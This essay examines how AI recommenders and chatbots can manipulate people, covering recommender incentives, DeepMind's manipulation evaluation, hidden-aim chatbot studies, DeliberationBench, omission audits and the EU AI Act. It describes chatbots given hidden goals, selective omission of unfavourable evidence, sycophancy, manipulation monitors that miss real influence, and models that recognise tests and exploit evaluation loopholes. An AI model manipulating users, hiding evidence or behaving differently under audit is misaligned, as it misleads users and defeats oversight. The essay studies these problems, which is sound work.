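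### Manipulation that nobody chose

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways AI systems can come to manipulate people. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to imitate human writing, some of which is manipulative. Developers also train systems on people's reactions, such as clicks, viewing time or approval, and manipulation may be a good way to get those reactions. For example, a recommender might steer people into a long video series that they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it.

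Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward the system receives in training. Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it shows a woman one post a day. A balanced report about her illness has a 50% chance of a click and doesn't change her, so she will keep clicking on half of the posts she sees. An alarming video has only a 40% chance of a click, but seeing it makes her anxious, and anxious people click on 70% of posts. The system will choose the report if it counts only that day's clicks. If it counts clicks over 30 days, it will choose the video, because the expected total is 20.7 clicks with the video and 15 with the report.

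Designers can try to prevent this by making the system plan as if its choices had no effect on the user's state of mind. That would deal with the alarming video, but it wouldn't help readers of the health website. Patients already click more often on favourable reports, so a system with no incentive to change anyone's beliefs would still filter out the unfavourable ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether influence of this kind is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible answers. One is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so an algorithm can manipulate people just as a person can. Another is that manipulation does require intention, which would rule out algorithms. A compromise is that only beings with intentions manipulate in the full sense, while technology does so in a looser sense. Other answers replace intention with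 carelessness. On Klenk's account, an algorithm would be manipulative if it operates without concern for revealing reasons to people. The carelessness could instead be the designers', if they did too little to keep the system from using manipulative methods.

Some human cases also suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how. By that standard, engineers who build a system to get clicks and never check what it shows people could be manipulators themselves.

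Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the victim instead, arguing that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever the source. Othello's complaint would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, however, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. On this view, a patient's behaviour can be manipulated through a website that has no intentions, but only if she was entitled to the results it left out. It is easier to argue that a hospital owes her those results than that a vitamin seller does.

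We can apply the tracking conditions without settling these questions about the software's intentions. If the website shows a trusting patient only the favourable trials, her belief about the drug will hardly depend on whether it works, just as with the adviser.

Intent still matters for blame, and it can help predict what a system will do next. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as planning for how that effect serves its objective. One way to test for intent is to change whether the effect serves the objective. If anxious people started clicking less, and the recommender then stopped showing alarming videos, this would suggest that it had been choosing them to make people anxious. Such a system might find another way to make people anxious if engineers removed the videos.

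### Measuring what a feed does to beliefs

People change even without a recommender, and a good news feed changes their beliefs by informing them, so the amount users change is a flawed measure of a recommender's influence. Some researchers therefore estimate what Carroll and colleagues call "natural shifts", the changes that would have happened without the recommender. These give a better comparison, but they are a poor baseline for a patient who would have learned nothing about her drug without the website.

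A more direct test would compare the feed with another way of choosing from the same articles, and check users' beliefs against known facts. Suppose a platform gives half its users their normal feed and the other half a random selection. Later, the first group accepts 70% of a list of true claims and 50% of a list of false ones, while the second accepts 60% and 25%. The normal feed has made users more willing to believe things in general, so they believe more truths, but their tracking score is only 20 points, compared with 35 for the others.

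Outside researchers can seldom run such a test. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers need permission from whoever owns the system and its data, and that owners rarely give it, because the results might damage their reputation. Klenk cites a Facebook experiment, published by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock in 2014, in which the recommender influenced users' emotional states. This is evidence that a feed can affect people without their choosing it, but the experiment concerned moods, not beliefs about facts.

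The experiments with Fox viewers and Beijing students do concern beliefs, but the researchers paid participants to watch or read unfamiliar news and quizzed them on it. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at an opposing article for only two seconds. A feed might also have a larger effect than a month of television, since it can adapt to each person and influence them for years. So we can't infer from either experiment how much a particular recommender changes what people believe.

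Users also have trouble noticing the filter. Unlike readers of the same newspaper, who can discuss what it left out, two people with personalised feeds may not know that they have seen different things. Asking users whether a feed has influenced them is of limited use. Carroll and colleagues warn that users may misunderstand how the system works, that even its designers may not fully understand it, and that people tend to say yes when a researcher suggests a particular influence.

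### Why a large effect doesn't prove manipulation

An AI assistant can respond to a patient's doubts one by one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems by early 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reviews experiments in which such systems were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

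Results like these are alarming only if the method is bad. Suppose the adviser has raised a patient's confidence in a useless drug from 50% to 84% while hiding the six failed trials. An assistant then tells her about those trials, and her confidence falls to 31%. The assistant has changed her confidence by 53 points, compared with the adviser's 34, but it did so by giving her the evidence he hid.

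In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulative outputs by how they work. Rationally persuasive outputs provide relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues add that rational persuasion can still do harm when someone lacks important information. In their example, a person has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

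The case of the adviser and his patient is hard to classify under these definitions. He gave her relevant facts, which suggests rational persuasion, but he also misrepresented information if a selection of true results can misrepresent the whole record. If it can't, an AI assistant could mislead her as badly as he did and still count as rationally persuasive.

This matters because facts seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues report that, in large experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its answers were, rather than on the size of the model or how well it tailored its message to the individual. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Persuasion with facts is more reassuring than flattery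 or threats, but the adviser also persuades with facts, and a chatbot instructed to promote one candidate is likely to pick facts that favour him. A listener who hears twenty true points in the candidate's favour may well be more convinced than one who hears three, without being any better informed about his failures.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite people to experience their output as the words of someone with intentions and understanding, even if people know better. He describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend who reassured her when she lost her job. The friend turns out to be a chatbot. She may trust it because it is patient and warm, but these qualities are poor evidence of whether it is right about a drug. The second tracking condition requires people to respond to evidence about whom to trust, and a pleasant manner can make that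 harder.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health. In the health task, people chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then divided them into three roughly equal groups. One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and explicit instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. A second group's chatbot had the same kind of goal, but the researchers didn't ask it to use those tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group read a set of cards instead. Afterwards everyone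 rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for the study. At the end, the researchers explained that the causes and products were fictitious.

To measure manipulation, the researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perceptions
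- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used another language model to find manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy, after checking its judgements against those of human raters. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from chatbots instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from chatbots without that instruction.

More manipulation didn't reliably produce more persuasion. On public policy, both kinds of chatbot changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, both again beat the cards, and the manipulative instructions increased the effect only for people who already leaned toward the chatbot's position. On health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference, while the one with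 those instructions was the most successful at reversing it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging other groups with more. The results for these tactics are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons.

Results also varied by country, with India differing from Britain and the United States on most measures. So a company that tests an assistant only on American voters can't assume it will affect Indian patients the same way.

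The evaluation barely tests for concealed evidence. Leaving out opposing evidence isn't one of the eight tactics, so an assistant could hide every side effect of a supplement, in calm and friendly language, and score zero. The comparison group doesn't help either, because its cards favoured one option, just as the chatbots did. The studies can therefore show whether a one-sided conversation persuades people more than one-sided cards, but not how much either would have persuaded people who had heard both sides. Adding a fourth group that read balanced cards would have answered this.

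### Arguing for either side

In the evaluation, the researchers also told some chatbots to argue for a policy and others against it, and some to promote the safer investment and others the riskier one. They counted how often people moved in the direction the chatbot was promoting. This bears more directly on truth, because if the same model can move people either way, what they end up believing depends on its instructions. But the main results combine both directions, so they don't show whether the better-supported side had an advantage.

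That advantage would be easier to measure with claims that are clearly true or false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is good news, since most such theories are false. But to find out whether the method favours the truth, researchers also need to have the same model argue for a conspiracy theory with similar people. Suppose 30 in 100 people give up a false theory when the model argues against it. If 30 in 100 also adopt one when the model argues for it, the model is equally persuasive whether or not its claim is true. If only 5 in 100 do, arguing for the truth makes the model considerably more persuasive.

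If the model argues equally well for both sides, its owner could still restrict it to arguing for what is true. But its users would then depend on the owner's judgement, as the patient depends on the benevolent expert's.

### Hidden aims, good and bad

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the adviser's consultation. They recruited 1,035 people in Britain and the United States, who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim that would benefit their owner, such as encouraging people to put more money into risky investments. Others had one that was supposed to benefit the user, and the rest had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement, for example that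 investing more money is generally beneficial even if the investments are risky.

Shen and colleagues then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations, and the ratings didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with a hidden aim and no further instructions steered people towards harmful choices almost as effectively as those with explicit psychological strategies. Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that monitoring a chatbot for manipulative language will miss much of what affects people.

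But the size of a change doesn't measure manipulation either. If one person becomes 20 points more cautious about risky investments after hearing good evidence that they often fail, and another becomes 20 points keener because the chatbot hid that evidence, both changes count the same in this comparison.

The chatbots with beneficial aims raise a familiar question about manipulation for someone's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may reduce her autonomy for a while, but he seems to support it overall. It would be better if he could help her openly. An assistant might do the same for a user who had told it about her decision. It would have a much weaker excuse if it, or the company that runs it, had decided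 what was good for her. In either case, it could usually tell her its aim.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked for a standard that people with different politics could accept. They asked whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as taking part in a deliberative poll, where citizens discuss balanced briefings with each other and with experts. They used four earlier American polls covering 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots.

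The experiment had 4,088 American participants. About three quarters discussed one of the subjects with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. About 44% of the main group said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about AI.

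Hewitt and colleagues found that the average change on each proposal was positively correlated with the change in the original poll, both for the political proposals and for those about AI. They found no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so the correlation probably came from the content of the discussions. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some of them much more enjoyable and convincing than others. That is mild evidence against the worry that people simply follow the chatbot they like best.

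The conversations differed from deliberation in one respect. The original polls had brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.31 points closer together, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, may explain this, though they didn't test it. Averages can hide sycophancy, because if a chatbot moves a policy's supporters up by one point and an equal number of opponents down by one, the average stays the same. However, the correlation with the polls also held within each party and among people who started out with similar opinions, so the chatbots can't merely have been agreeing with everyone.

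A chatbot can also match a deliberative poll without tracking the truth. If the poll's briefing and the chatbot's training data both omit the same drawback of a policy, the poll and the chatbot will move people in the same direction and leave them misinformed. Or a chatbot might mention a drawback that the briefing omitted, and it would then be a mistake to mark it down for disagreeing with the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and don't recommend training models to match the polls. They also excluded issues such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

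The comparison is more useful as a warning. If a model shifted people's views on a proposal to regulate AI companies in the opposite direction from a poll, and its developer stood to gain, someone should check what the model told them.

### Finding out what an assistant leaves out

An assistant has to leave something out of every answer, so a single omission is weak evidence of concealment. The rough test for concealment was whether the adviser would have mentioned a trial if it had come out the other way. We can check this for an assistant, though we can only guess for a human adviser.

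An auditor could give the assistant a file on an invented drug, with six favourable trials and four unfavourable ones, and ask many times whether a patient should take it. The auditor could then reverse every result, leaving four favourable trials and six unfavourable ones, and ask again. An assistant that is merely brief will omit favourable and unfavourable results at about the same rate, while one that filters will omit mainly the unfavourable results in both versions of the file.

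The table shows how confident a patient would typically be after different kinds of answer, if she started at 50% and assumed she had heard everything. It uses the same odds as the ten-trial example.

| What the assistant mentions | Drug works | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 69% | 31% |
| 60% of all trials, whatever the result | 62% | 38% |
| 90% of favourable trials and 30% of unfavourable ones | 85% | 67% |
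| Only favourable trials | 92% | 84% |

The assistants in the second and third rows mention about the same number of trials. The brief one leaves the patient less certain than she could have been, but on the right side of 50% in both cases. The filtering one makes her fairly confident in a useless drug, even though it mentions some failed trials. A patient who noticed those failures might think the assistant was balanced.

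Unlike the adviser's patient, she can also ask the assistant whether any trials failed. If she asks before taking the drug and gets a full answer, the first omission did limited damage. If the assistant changes the subject or lists only one of six failures, the omission is systematic. The auditor should therefore test follow-up questions too. But the patient has to think of asking, and a fluent answer that seems complete gives her no reason to. An assistant could help by adding one sentence that says how many trials there were.

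A second opinion from another AI assistant may help less than one from another doctor. The six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in much the same way, and models trained on similar texts may well have the same gaps. If so, their agreement adds little assurance that they are right.

An audit can also go wrong because the assistant behaves differently during it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A file on an obviously invented drug might reveal that the conversation is a test. Auditors could make their files more realistic and compare the results with a sample of real conversations that users have agreed to share.

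### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A 2023 draft, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, spelled out the conditions in more detail:

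1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

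Suppose an assistant says only true things about drugs but always leaves out the unfavourable trials. This fairly clearly satisfies the second condition, since a patient can't make an informed decision without knowing that most of the trials failed. It also satisfies the third whenever she would have refused the drug had she known about those trials.

The first condition is harder. Nothing the assistant says is subliminal or false, so the condition is met only if its selection of evidence is purposefully manipulative or deceptive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed interpreting "purposefully manipulative" by looking at whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it can be understood as planning to do so, and how covert the influence is. If the assistant learned to hide failed trials because a drug company rewarded it in training for every sale, it would probably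 meet this standard. If it picked up the habit from medical journals that seldom publish failures, it probably wouldn't, because it would have no incentive to influence anyone, though the patient would be equally misinformed.

The condition about harm excludes many more cases. An assistant that hides a drug's risk of liver failure could plainly cause significant harm, but one that persuades a million people to spend €10 each on a useless supplement may not significantly harm any of them. An assistant that always leaves out one party's achievements might change an election without causing any voter an identifiable injury. Akbulut and colleagues observe that small harms to individuals can add up to large harms to society, and the draft's mention of groups might let a court take this into account. Some such condition is still reasonable, because without it regulators might have to investigate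 every trivial omission, such as an incomplete answer to a question about restaurants.

Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation in his 2025 book on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to artificial intelligence, among other things. Such a right needn't depend on harm. Sunstein describes manipulation broadly, as a failure to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Under that description, the patient could complain about the filtered trials even if the drug cured her, and the voter could complain too.

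It is hard to say what the right requires. Respecting someone's capacity to choose can't mean telling her everything, and a company could defend almost any single omission by saying the answer had to be short. The right would be easier to enforce against a pattern of omissions than against a single one. Brevity wouldn't explain why an assistant mentioned 90% of favourable results but only 30% of unfavourable ones over thousands of conversations.

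Sunstein also applies the right to "sludge", meaning deliberately making some choices harder than they need to be. An assistant that disclosed failed trials only after a patient had asked four times would be a plausible example, if the company that owns it had designed it to do that. If nobody had designed it that way, the patient's complaint would have to be that the company hadn't checked, or that it had seen audit results and left the assistant unchanged.
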